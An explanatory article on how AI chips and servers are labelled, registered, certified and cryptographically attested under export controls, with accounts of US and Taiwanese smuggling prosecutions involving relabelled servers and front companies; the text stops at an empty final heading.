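# Identifying and regulating unregistered or unlabelled AI hardware

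## What makes a piece of AI hardware unlabelled, unregistered or uncertified?

AI hardware is the physical equipment people use to train and run AI systems. Its main component is the AI accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the large amount of arithmetic these systems need. Manufacturers usually give each device an identifier, such as a serial number on a sticker or a number stored in the silicon. Governments may also require an exporter to get a licence before shipping certain chips abroad, or a dealer to have evidence of safety approval before selling a robot. A device may be unlabelled because its sticker is gone, uncertified because its maker never sought approval, or unregistered because no official register exists. Any one of these can be true without the others, though people often use the three words interchangeably.

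The difference between unlabelled, unregistered and uncertified hardware has begun to matter to legislators. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A tag could be a sticker, a number in the silicon, a line in a database or a signal from the chip, and each fails differently.

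### Why governments want to tell one device from another

Export control is the most pressing reason to identify individual chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge, explains in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that such chips can help to develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. Officials enforcing the restriction have to determine whether a chip in one country is the same chip that was licensed for export to another. They can't tell from the model name, because every chip of that model shares it.

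Product-safety authorities, by contrast, need to know whether anyone checked a robot's design against the safety requirements, because a robot can injure someone wherever it came from. After an accident, they also need to know which manufacturer to pursue.

A third use, further off, is verifying international limits on AI training. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a February 2024 summary of a report by nineteen experts on computing power, presents chips as a good place to apply rules to AI development. In theory, anyone can copy data and algorithms endlessly, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to possess. Haydn Belfield, one of the report's lead authors, compares AI training to uranium enrichment, where regulators concentrate on an input that has to go through a long, difficult and expensive process. If governments ever agreed to limit the largest training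 runs, a count of chips would help outsiders judge whether a country was complying. This use requires the most complete records. Customs officers can act on a single diverted server, but someone verifying a national limit needs a nearly complete count, because uncounted chips could be used to exceed the limit.

### Which devices the rules cover

Manufacturers sell AI hardware at several levels, one inside another. They mount chips on boards and fit the boards into servers beside ordinary central processors (CPUs). Data-centre operators then wire servers together into clusters. A 2026 brochure from the server maker Gigabyte lists an Nvidia system called Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) and 36 CPUs. A serial number on the outside of such a system identifies the system but not the individual GPUs inside, and it stays the same when a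 technician replaces a faulty one.

An export licence is a government's permission to send specified goods to a specified recipient. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the goods, the destination and the user. US regulations sort goods by classification number. The two numbers that matter most for AI are 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers, assemblies and components containing a chip in the upper tier of 3A090. The figures below come from the October 2023 text, which BIS has since amended.

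The central measure is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts a multiply-and-add as two operations. A chip whose datasheet gives 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the main threshold. A chip scoring only 1,600 also reaches the upper tier if its performance density, the score divided by the area of its advanced silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Splitting a large chip into two equal chips gives each one half the score but the same density, so the density test prevents chipmakers from avoiding the main threshold this way. A second tier covers less powerful data-centre chips below these limits.

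Current hardware is far above the threshold. Gigabyte lists a preliminary figure of 1,260 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for the NVL72, or 17,500 trillion for each of its 72 GPUs. Each chip therefore scores 140,000, about 29 times the threshold.

Most consumer graphics cards fall outside 3A090. Under the 2023 text, it does not apply to a chip that scores below 4,800 and that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The RTX 4090D, a gaming card that Nvidia made for China, was permitted, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* notes that the 4,800 limit applies to processors for both data centres and personal computers, although the 2023 rule created a licence exception that exporters of consumer cards above the limit could use.

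A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk proposes a register of advanced AI chips. It would exclude the weaker processors in cars and appliances, as well as gaming chips that are about as powerful as AI chips but have slower connections to other chips. A fast gaming card could therefore need an export licence but not belong in the register. The Cambridge report's experts would also leave out small-scale and non-AI computing.

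Robots and other machines come under 4A090 only if the computer inside them holds a chip over the limit. Most of the law that applies to them is product law, which treats the machine as a whole. A cluster is harder to classify because it isn't shipped as a single object, but regulators have started to regulate clusters by how they are used. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026. Under it, a data-centre operator may need a licence if it starts using covered chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were already on its site and have not moved.

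### Who records an accelerator on its way

A company such as Nvidia designs an accelerator, names the model and publishes the performance figures that its export category depends on. A foundry, typically TSMC in Taiwan, makes the chip on a silicon wafer. The chip's earliest individual record consists of its lot, its wafer and its position on the wafer. A packaging company, sometimes the foundry itself, then joins the processor to its memory and tests the result.

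US law already reaches into this early stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) took effect in January 2025 and tightened the duties of foundries and packagers. As PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* explains, a foundry or packager exporting an advanced logic chip has to presume that it is an upper-tier data-centre chip. To overcome the presumption it needs one of the following:

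- a statement from a chip designer that BIS has approved or authorised;
- a statement from a packager on an official list;
- packaging outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, with a statement of the transistor count.

Certain designers in Taiwan and partner countries could count as authorised until 13 April 2026, a deadline the Bureau of Industry and Security later extended to 31 December. All of these statements concern the type of chip and do not identify the individual chip in the box.

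After packaging, companies keep records out of commercial habit. A server maker puts its own serial number on the finished machine, and warranty claims give it a reason to record which boards went into it. A distributor has its invoices. Official paperwork resumes at export, when a US exporter files a declaration in the government's Automated Export System and must keep its records for five years.

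Even the special route for sales to China assesses chips by type and batch. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Applicants must give the chip's specifications and send every shipment through an independent laboratory in the United States. The laboratory may test a representative sample of each batch, so an individual chip can go through the strictest check in the system without anyone examining it.

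Data centre operators keep the inventory of their hardware, but manufacturers have recently become involved again. Eastland reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies that rent out AI computing power, to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. Tracking is weakest at resale. Tang and Tran (2026) note in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that buyers in China can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide who receives them.

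According to an essay in Asterisk, tracking advanced AI chips is technically easy because fewer than two dozen facilities in the world can produce them. That is true of the first entry in a chip's record, but keeping the record accurate through several resales depends on far more people, some of whom have reason to leave a sale out.

### Four properties that people confuse

A *label* is a readable mark on the outside of a device, such as a serial-number sticker. A device without one is unlabelled. Labels are cheap and anyone can read them, but they last only as long as the surface they are on.

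A *built-in identity* is electronic, such as a number that the manufacturer writes permanently into the silicon or, in newer chips, a secret key that lets an outsider check that the chip is the one it appears to be. Asterisk's essay calls the manufacturers' unique numbers "relatively hard to remove".

A *register entry* is a record that links a device to an owner, a place or a history of transfers. It is kept separately from the device, so it survives if someone removes the label, but it becomes inaccurate if the device moves and nobody updates it. A device is unregistered if it is missing from a register that should include it according to a law, a proposal or its manufacturer. The term therefore does not usefully apply to a gaming card that no one has ever proposed to list.

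Here, a *certificate* is the official approval or conformity mark that a law requires before a device is sold or used. It normally covers a product model, so ten thousand identical robots can share one. Engineers also use the word for a digital certificate, a signed file used to verify a chip's secret key. A digital certificate is part of the device's built-in identity and does not affect whether the device is legal to sell.

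| Case | Label | Built-in identity | Register entry | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine chip, sticker gone | No | Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Labelled chip in no register | Yes | Yes | No | Unaffected |
| Registered machine, no conformity mark | Usually | Often | Yes | Missing or unproven |
| Counterfeit with a plausible serial number | False | Not a genuine one | Only by borrowing another device's | None of its own |

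A genuine chip without its sticker has lost the least identifying information. It still falls under 3A090, because that category depends on performance, and the manufacturer can still identify it by its electronic number once it is powered on. The missing sticker matters in a warehouse or at customs, where officers inspect boxes and unpowered boards. It does not prove wrongdoing, because stickers also come off in ordinary repair.

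Labelled chips that appear in no register may well be the norm. Asterisk's essay described a chip register as something governments would still have to create, and the Cambridge summary of February 2024 listed an international one among "exploratory" options. As of 4 December 2026, the nearest American measure was still a bill. Its March 2026 committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site as one way to comply. Such an inventory would not be a general register, because it would cover exported chips but not those that stay in the United States. None of these works surveys what other governments do, so whether any country keeps a general register of AI chips remains unconfirmed as of early December 2026. A chip's absence from a register is a warning sign only where a register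 exists, and according to the Cambridge report, tracking could itself feed a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

Robots are more likely than chips to be registered but lack a conformity mark. Suppose a hospital lists a delivery robot in its inventory, with a number, a room and a date of purchase. The entry lets anyone find the robot but doesn't show that it is safe. In the European Union the relevant mark is usually the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets the applicable requirements. If the mark is missing, the manufacturer may never have done the compliance work, or the plate carrying it may have fallen off a compliant machine. The manufacturer's documents, unlike the hospital's inventory, can show which happened.

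Counterfeits are the hardest case because they can pass a careless check of any kind. If a forger copies the serial number of a real accelerator, a clerk who looks up the number finds a valid record, which shows only that a chip with that number exists somewhere. A clerk who comes across both devices can detect the fraud, but that may take years. A performance test can expose a weak chip with a stronger chip's label, but a laboratory that tests only samples may never select it. The dependable test is to make the chip prove its identity with a secret that the forger could not copy, which works only if the maker built such a secret into the chip.

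## How is an AI chip or server identified?

A server holding AI chips has identifiers at every level, from its shipping carton down to the silicon. Almost all of them are plain numbers that anyone who has read them can print on something else. The exception is the secret key inside some newer chips. Many chips have no such key, and many inspectors have no way to switch the machine on, so inspectors often have to rely on the weaker identifiers. They learn most when two of these do not match.

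### Labels on the carton, chassis and board

The server maker or a shipper writes the carton label, which a customs officer can read by eye or with a barcode scanner without opening the box. Anyone with a printer can replace the label, and honest distributors also do so when they repack a mixed order.

The chassis serial number identifies the whole machine. The server maker prints it on a sticker on the case and usually also stores it in the machine's electronics, where an administrator can read it over the network. On some systems, Nvidia's command-line tool for monitoring GPUs, nvidia-smi, also reports the serial number of the chassis around each GPU, along with the GPU's slot and tray. Anyone can peel off the sticker in seconds, but changing the electronic copy to match a new one takes more skill.

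Nvidia's data-centre boards have their own serial-number tags. To read one, someone has to open the server and often pull the board out. Several GPUs on one board can share a serial number, so a count of serial numbers may be lower than the number of chips. Boards also have part numbers, which a clerk can easily copy down by mistake instead of the serial number. A part number identifies a type of board, and thousands of boards share it.

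The chipmaker or packager marks the package, the housing around the silicon, with a model name and production codes. On a data-centre GPU, the heat sink usually covers this marking, so an inspector has to dismantle the cooling to see it, and few inspections go that far. Package markings are also unreliable on their own, because re-marking old or weak parts is a long-established form of electronics fraud.

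### Numbers that software reports

Once the server is running, an administrator can read each GPU's identifiers without touching it. The two most important are the serial number, which matches the one on the board's tag, and the universally unique identifier (UUID), a long hexadecimal string that belongs to the individual GPU. According to Nvidia's *Device Queries*, the UUID does not correspond to anything printed on the board, so a person who has only seen the tag does not know it. Nvidia also provides a 64-bit identifier for each device.

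Nvidia describes the serial number and the UUID as globally unique and immutable. But an inspector reads them through a driver and an operating system that the owner controls and could have altered to report false values. An auditor who suspects this would do better to move the board into their own computer. The board also has to be installed and powered on, so a customs officer can't identify a boxed board this way.

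Consumer cards report serial numbers less consistently. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a contributor checked output that users had posted online and found that GeForce gaming cards always gave "N/A" for the serial number. The sample was informal, and the finding may not hold for newer cards. The contributor plausibly attributes it to several companies making GeForce boards without any obvious coordination of their numbering.

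Recent data-centre GPUs can be divided into smaller virtual devices, each with its own UUID. An auditor who counts these devices as chips will overcount, while counting board serial numbers instead may lead to an undercount.

### The number in the silicon

An electronic chip ID (ECID) is a number stored in the chip. nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes the usual scheme, which follows the 2013 edition of IEEE 1149.1, an industry standard for testing chips. The factory writes the number while testing the chip on the wafer, before packaging. The number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's coordinates on that wafer. It is therefore unique, since only one chip can come from, for example, lot 4417, wafer 9, column 5, row 3.

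The factory stores a chip's identifying number in one-time fuses, each holding one bit. A fresh fuse reads as 0, and the factory turns it into a 1 by breaking a tiny metal link that no electrical signal can restore. Changing 1010 into 0110 would mean repairing the first fuse, so nobody can simply overwrite the old number with a new one.

A little arithmetic shows how much this restricts a forger. Suppose the ID has 64 bits and that both the existing number and the wanted number are random. For each bit, the change is impossible only when the chip has a 1 and the forger wants a 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The chance that all 64 bits allow the change is

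(3/4)^64 ≈ 1 in 100 million.

Real IDs are not random, so this is only an illustration. Someone could still corrupt a chip's number, but that would be suspicious because the corrupted number would almost certainly match no chip that the factory made. Giving a chip a chosen number would mean removing its package and rebuilding circuitry with laboratory equipment, one chip at a time. nacicankaya expects analysis laboratories to find traces of such work, but knows of no published demonstration of one of the proposed tests.

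Reading the number is much easier. An inspector connects a standard adapter to the chip's test port, a group of four or five pins exposed on the circuit board, without opening the package. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association that nacicankaya quotes, says buyers can use inexpensive tools to check the number against the package markings. However, chipmakers often restrict test ports for security reasons, and nacicankaya does not demonstrate the method on an Nvidia data-centre board.

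An ECID is hard to alter, but anyone who has read it can put it in a false document or build a device that returns it. It also identifies a chip only to someone who has the factory's list. nacicankaya infers that TSMC keeps such a list and wants the company to commit to it publicly, but TSMC has not confirmed that a complete list exists.

### Device keys and unclonable functions

Another device cannot repeat a chip's device key, because the chip never reveals it. This key, called the private key, is one of a pair of numbers and produces signatures. Anyone may see the other number, the public key, and use it to check those signatures, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a technical page from a vendor of security software, the factory burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100, and Nvidia's certificate authority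 issues a certificate for the matching public key. This is consistent with a diagram in Nvidia's talk on the H100's design, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, which includes a block labelled "IK Fuses".

According to Nvidia, its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was the first to have the root of trust, the small, protected circuitry on which every later check relies, on the chip itself. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the H100, H200, H800, H20 and the newer B200 among the GPUs that support its confidential mode, in which the chip protects data from the server's operator. Nvidia made the H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so chips sold under export limits can have strong identities too.

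A key installed in a chip at the factory is most useful when the chip's paperwork is missing. Infineon, a German chipmaker, considered physically guarding its microcontrollers through final programming and testing. Erik Wood, its senior director of cryptography, told Semiconductor Engineering that this would have made a $2 part a $5 part (*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*). Infineon instead put a key in each device, which lets a customer without the paperwork check that the chip came from Infineon and that nobody compromised it on the way.

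A physically unclonable function (PUF) is another way to give a chip a secret. It derives the secret from random manufacturing differences, so nobody has to write a number into the chip. In a common design, circuitry reads a block of memory cells just after power-up. Each cell settles at 0 or 1 because of microscopic differences between its transistors, which the factory cannot control. The pattern differs from chip to chip but is nearly the same each time a given chip powers up. Heat and age flip some of the cells, so error correction has to recover the same key from a pattern with perhaps 50 wrong bits in 1,000.

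A PUF's key does not exist while the power is off, so an attacker cannot find it in the chip's storage. But a forger can also build a chip with a PUF, and its key would work just as well. The manufacturer therefore still has to read each chip's public key at the factory and certify it, as it would for a stored key, so that outsiders can tell genuine chips from fakes.

Extracting a key from fuses would require skilled laboratory work. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight warned in the same article that the danger continues after a data centre retires its hardware. Someone who recovered the secrets from a discarded chip could, in theory, give that chip's identity to a different processor. Manufacturers can revoke the certificate if someone notices two chips using it.

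### Attestation, step by step

Attestation is how a chip proves its identity and state to an outsider. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, outlines the steps for Hopper GPUs, and Nvidia's documentation supports the outline.

1. The verifier, perhaps a customer or an auditor, generates a random number for this one occasion, a *nonce*.
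2. The verifier sends the nonce to the GPU through its driver. A processor on the GPU collects measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of the firmware and settings in use, and the GPU signs the measurements and the nonce together.
3. The verifier obtains the GPU's certificate and follows the chain of signatures behind it. One authority vouches for the chip's public key, a higher authority vouches for that one, and the chain ends at Nvidia's root certificate, which the verifier already trusts.
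4. The verifier asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that gives the current status of its device identity certificates.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the GPU's public key and confirms that the nonce is the one from step 1. A recording of an earlier reply fails here, because it contains an old nonce.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with signed reference values, which Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements.

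The chain in step 3 can have several levels. For one of its network switch trays, Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* lists a root authority, an identity authority below it, and provisioning authorities at the manufacturing sites, which certify the devices directly. An attacker who took over a provisioning authority could certify fakes, which is one reason verifiers need the revocation check.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results of verification: an overall verdict, the hardware model, a device identifier, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging features are enabled, and the outcome of each check. None of these results shows whether the customer is supposed to have that particular GPU. Every genuine H100 with approved firmware passes, including a stolen one. To detect that one genuine GPU has been swapped for another, the verifier has to compare the device identifier with an outside record,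 such as the list of GPUs the customer bought, and Nvidia's procedure does not include that step.

Nvidia has users run its attestation tool on GPUs attached to a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software environment that the server's operator cannot look into. An owner can set this up, but an inspector at a port generally cannot. A check can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* suggests reinstalling the software if a root certificate file is missing, and repeating the test or changing the driver version if the nonces do not match. An auditor should rule out these causes before calling a board fake.

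The procedure also depends heavily on the manufacturer. Users can verify a chip through Nvidia's cloud service or on their own machine, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local version still fetches reference values and revocation data from Nvidia. Nvidia's separate security chips, according to its *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*, support only certificates that lead back to an Nvidia root. A government that distrusted Nvidia, or the country where Nvidia is based, would therefore have to rely on the company to establish which chips are genuine. A specification from the Open Compute Project, a data-centre hardware group, defines the issuer of an identity certificate more broadly. The specification, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, says the issuer can be any entity that runs a certificate system, not only the chip's maker.

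No single device key covers everything in a server. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for network cards and switch chips as well. The most reliable electronic identity for a whole server is therefore a list of its parts' identities, which changes whenever a technician replaces a part.

### Counterfeits and the standards for authentic parts

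A counterfeit accelerator is often a real chip sold as something it is not: an older or weaker model with a new label, a factory reject, or a worn board that a dealer sells as new. Attestation exposes a false model name on recent GPUs because the certified identity and hardware model come from the chip. It does not expose wear, because use does not change the chip's identity or model.

Buyers can check a GPU's counters for signs of wear. Nvidia's software can report the total time the GPU has had its driver loaded. The GPU's lifetime counts of memory errors survive a restart, and on the Ampere generation and later, users cannot clear them. If a "new" board shows 15,000 hours, someone has probably run it for about 20 months. A few hours are weak evidence of earlier use, because manufacturers test boards before selling them.

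Older chips and ordinary components have no key to check, and the main anti-counterfeiting standards address such parts. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes AS5553, on how aerospace and defence buyers should avoid counterfeit electronic parts, and AS6171, on test methods such as visual inspection, X-ray imaging and electrical testing. These tests can show that a part is suspect, but they do not identify the individual part.

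Electronic identity has its own standards. IEEE 1149.1 covers the test port and the ECID, and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) covers the messages exchanged between a verifier and a device. Nvidia's *SPDM DSP0274*, written for its network devices, lists commands to fetch a certificate, issue a challenge and read measurements. Because SPDM is a shared standard, an auditor could in principle check different manufacturers' devices in much the same way, but would still need each manufacturer's root certificate and reference values.

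### When the label, the board and the chip disagree

Suppose an auditor opens a server with eight GPUs. The server maker has a build list for that chassis number, showing which eight boards it installed and which GPU was on each. The auditor reads the chassis label, the board tags and the identifying numbers that the software reports, runs attestation, and compares everything with the list.

| Finding | Suspicious explanation | Innocent explanation |
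|---|---|---|
| Chassis label is wrong; boards and chips belong together | Someone relabelled the server to hide its origin | A technician moved the parts into a new case |
| Label is right; boards are wrong; each chip matches its board | Someone removed the original boards and sold them | The maker replaced boards under warranty |
| Label and boards are right; a chip is wrong | Someone copied a board's numbers or moved its chip | A workshop replaced the GPU on the board |
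| A board's tag differs from the serial number in software | Someone swapped the tags | A refurbisher reused a cover with its tag still on |
| Label, boards and chips all disagree | Someone assembled the server from diverted parts | The server is refurbished or a laboratory machine |
| Chips are genuine but in no sales record | Someone took them before sale | They are engineering samples, or a clerk made an error |
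| Chips fail attestation | They are counterfeit | The model is too old, or the software is at fault |

Swapped labels have featured in US smuggling prosecutions, so an auditor has reason to take the middle column seriously. The number of mismatched boards helps show which column is right. If 5 per cent of boards need replacing each year and they fail independently, the chance that an eight-GPU server has at least one replacement within a year is 1 − 0.95^8, or about one in three, so a single mismatched board is not unusual. The chance that all eight fail separately in the same year is 0.05^8, about 4 in 100 billion. If all eight are mismatched, they almost certainly have a common cause. That cause could be innocent, since a technician may have replaced the whole assembly at once, but the replacement would have left a service record.

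When a server's boards have been replaced, an auditor does best to ask where the originals went. If eight boards were returned as faulty, the warranty department that received them can provide their serial numbers. If the owner cannot say where they are, the auditor has eight missing boards to trace, even if the replacements appear to be in order.

An auditor needs to take more care when the label, boards and chips each point to a different server, because none of them alone is a reliable guide to the machine's history. The auditor should start with the chips, whose certified identities are the hardest to fake, ask the manufacturer who first bought each one, and then work outwards to the boards and label. A refurbisher's invoices may explain the whole mismatch, since refurbishers have good reason to combine working parts from several broken servers, which is not illegal in itself.

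Engineering samples, the early chips that a designer sends to partners for testing before the product goes on sale, are also hard to identify. They may have unusual markings, preliminary firmware or no final certificate, and they may never appear in the ordinary sales records. An auditor can mistake a sample for a counterfeit, and a dealer can pass off a counterfeit as a sample. To check, an auditor can ask the designer for its list of who received samples.

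### What a proven identity leaves open

In Semiconductor Engineering's article, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus says buyers have long asked whether a chip is authentic and whether they can trace how it reached them. He says export controls add the question of whether it has since moved somewhere it should not be. In his example, someone picks up a system in Canada and flies it to North Korea. The system would pass the same identity check in either country.

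Attestation results do not include a chip's location, but Nvidia could learn roughly where some of its GPUs connect to the internet. Under the privacy notice in Nvidia's *Introduction* to its remote attestation service, the company collects users' IP addresses together with certificates that uniquely identify their GPUs. However, an IP address can give the wrong location, and the service has no record of a GPU whose owner never uses it. Checks that time a chip's replies are an attempt to get firmer evidence of where it is.

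A chip's cryptographic key identifies the device, not its owner, so a stolen H100 signs just as it did before the theft. Ownership has to be established from invoices or transfer records, or by a court.

Identifying a chip also reveals almost nothing about how it is used. The measurements cover the firmware and driver, not the programs that run on top of them. Nvidia's monitoring software reports how busy a GPU is, but only as the percentage of a short sampling period, a second or less, in which any program was running on it. A GPU training a language model and one simulating the weather can both show 100 per cent.

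## How has AI hardware escaped its labels and records?

In the smuggling cases that US prosecutors have brought since 2025, people falsified the sticker, the customer's name, the destination or the description on the customs form. Prosecutors do not describe anyone altering the identity stored inside a chip. Someone was supposed to check each of the falsified records, and the cases differ mainly in who noticed that they were false.

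Much of the detail in this section comes from charging documents, which are not findings of guilt. A criminal complaint sets out the grounds for an arrest, and an indictment is a grand jury's decision that a case should go to trial. A guilty plea is a defendant's admission in court, and it does not establish anyone else's guilt.

### Dummy servers with serial numbers

The largest case concerns servers that Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer, is widely believed to have built. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be their end user.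 A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already left for China. Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again in December, when the US Commerce Department inspected. Sun and another broker allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes before the visit, and Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

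The end-user papers were false, and so were the labels that should have exposed them. The audit failed because the number of boxes and stickers looked right. Powering on a few machines to read the GPUs' identifiers would have revealed the replicas, which had no identifiers to read. Surveillance cameras recorded the brokers working on the stickers, but the Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious.

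Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers with Nvidia chips to China*. Liaw denies the charges, and Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in August, after an independent review, that its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

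### An invented brand

In a separate investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

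Court papers that The Wire China examined show that the method changed as checks began to work. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight GPUs each, from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The shipping paperwork described the boards as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy News, a Texas news outlet. The boards got through both Lenovo's customer check and customs, and were flown to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

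The next order was for 300 baseboards, and this time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. Lenovo accepted that too, but BIS agents detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February 2025.

After that, chips began to go through warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that workers there, directed by an IT businessman named Fanyue Gong, replaced Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. Exporters then declared the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada. The new labels made the false customs description harder to catch, because an officer who opened a box would no longer see Nvidia's name. Investigators found five such shipments.

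In May 2025 a tip about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse exposed the scheme. An undercover agent watched workers relabelling chips, and the next day agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken it, and offered $1 million for its return. Before paying, they sent a team to compare the "SANDKYAN" boards with photographs of boards carrying Nvidia labels. Prosecutors accuse Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, of organising that team. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

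Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer that falsified its identity and paperwork. The court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked in the same article whether the company should have checked its customer more thoroughly.

### Customers who were not the customers

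Every US prosecution described here involves a false customer or destination, and often no other deception. A genuine chip with a correct serial number can be shipped in its original packaging to a company that exists mainly on paper.

A front company may not need a real business to buy GPUs for smuggling. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology to China* (2025), four people used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never did any real-estate business, as a front to buy Nvidia GPUs. They allegedly exported 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, of ten supercomputers containing H100s and of 50 H200s. Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied GPUs for the scheme.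 Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes him as the owner of a licensed distributor of Nvidia products. If the allegations are true, vetting by the distributor was no safeguard, because its owner was part of the scheme.

In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that in one order Lui allegedly bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, and that a packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. Exporters needed a licence for China but not, at the time, for Malaysia, so the false destination avoided the licence requirement. Soon afterwards an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China, in an email that is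 now part of the evidence.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. According to 24tv.ua's *Працівник Nvidia та 8 його спільників контрабандою постачали передові ШІ-сервери до Китаю*, a Ukrainian report that relays The Guardian's reporting, 74 of the servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and 8 through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 stayed in Taiwan. Some defendants allegedly set up a shell company in Japan, with fake websites and forged documents. Nvidia requires staff to visit any customer who buys more than eight such servers. Prosecutors say an Nvidia manager nevertheless authorised the release of the chips.

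Vetting worked in one case, in which Tommy Shad English, an American IT dealer, tried to buy servers in the name of a company in Thailand, allegedly on behalf of buyers in China. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports an order for 232 servers at $61,788,560. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* reports a larger order of 750 servers for about $170 million, which may have included the 232. English signed a certificate that the servers were not destined for China.

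The server maker, probably Supermicro, became uneasy in January 2024 when English asked it to copy two partners into an email about compliance. One partner's company was in China, and the server maker found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chip maker, probably Nvidia, then could not verify the Thai end user, and the server maker put the order on hold and refunded the deposit. A second attempt in April, with a different Thai company, also failed. BIS had also received an anonymous email with screenshots of the correspondence. Nvidia told CRN that the case shows its "due diligence process works well". The process worked in this case, but a careless email raised the concern, and a buyer who kept his partners out of the correspondence would have been harder to catch.

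### Dies for a hidden customer

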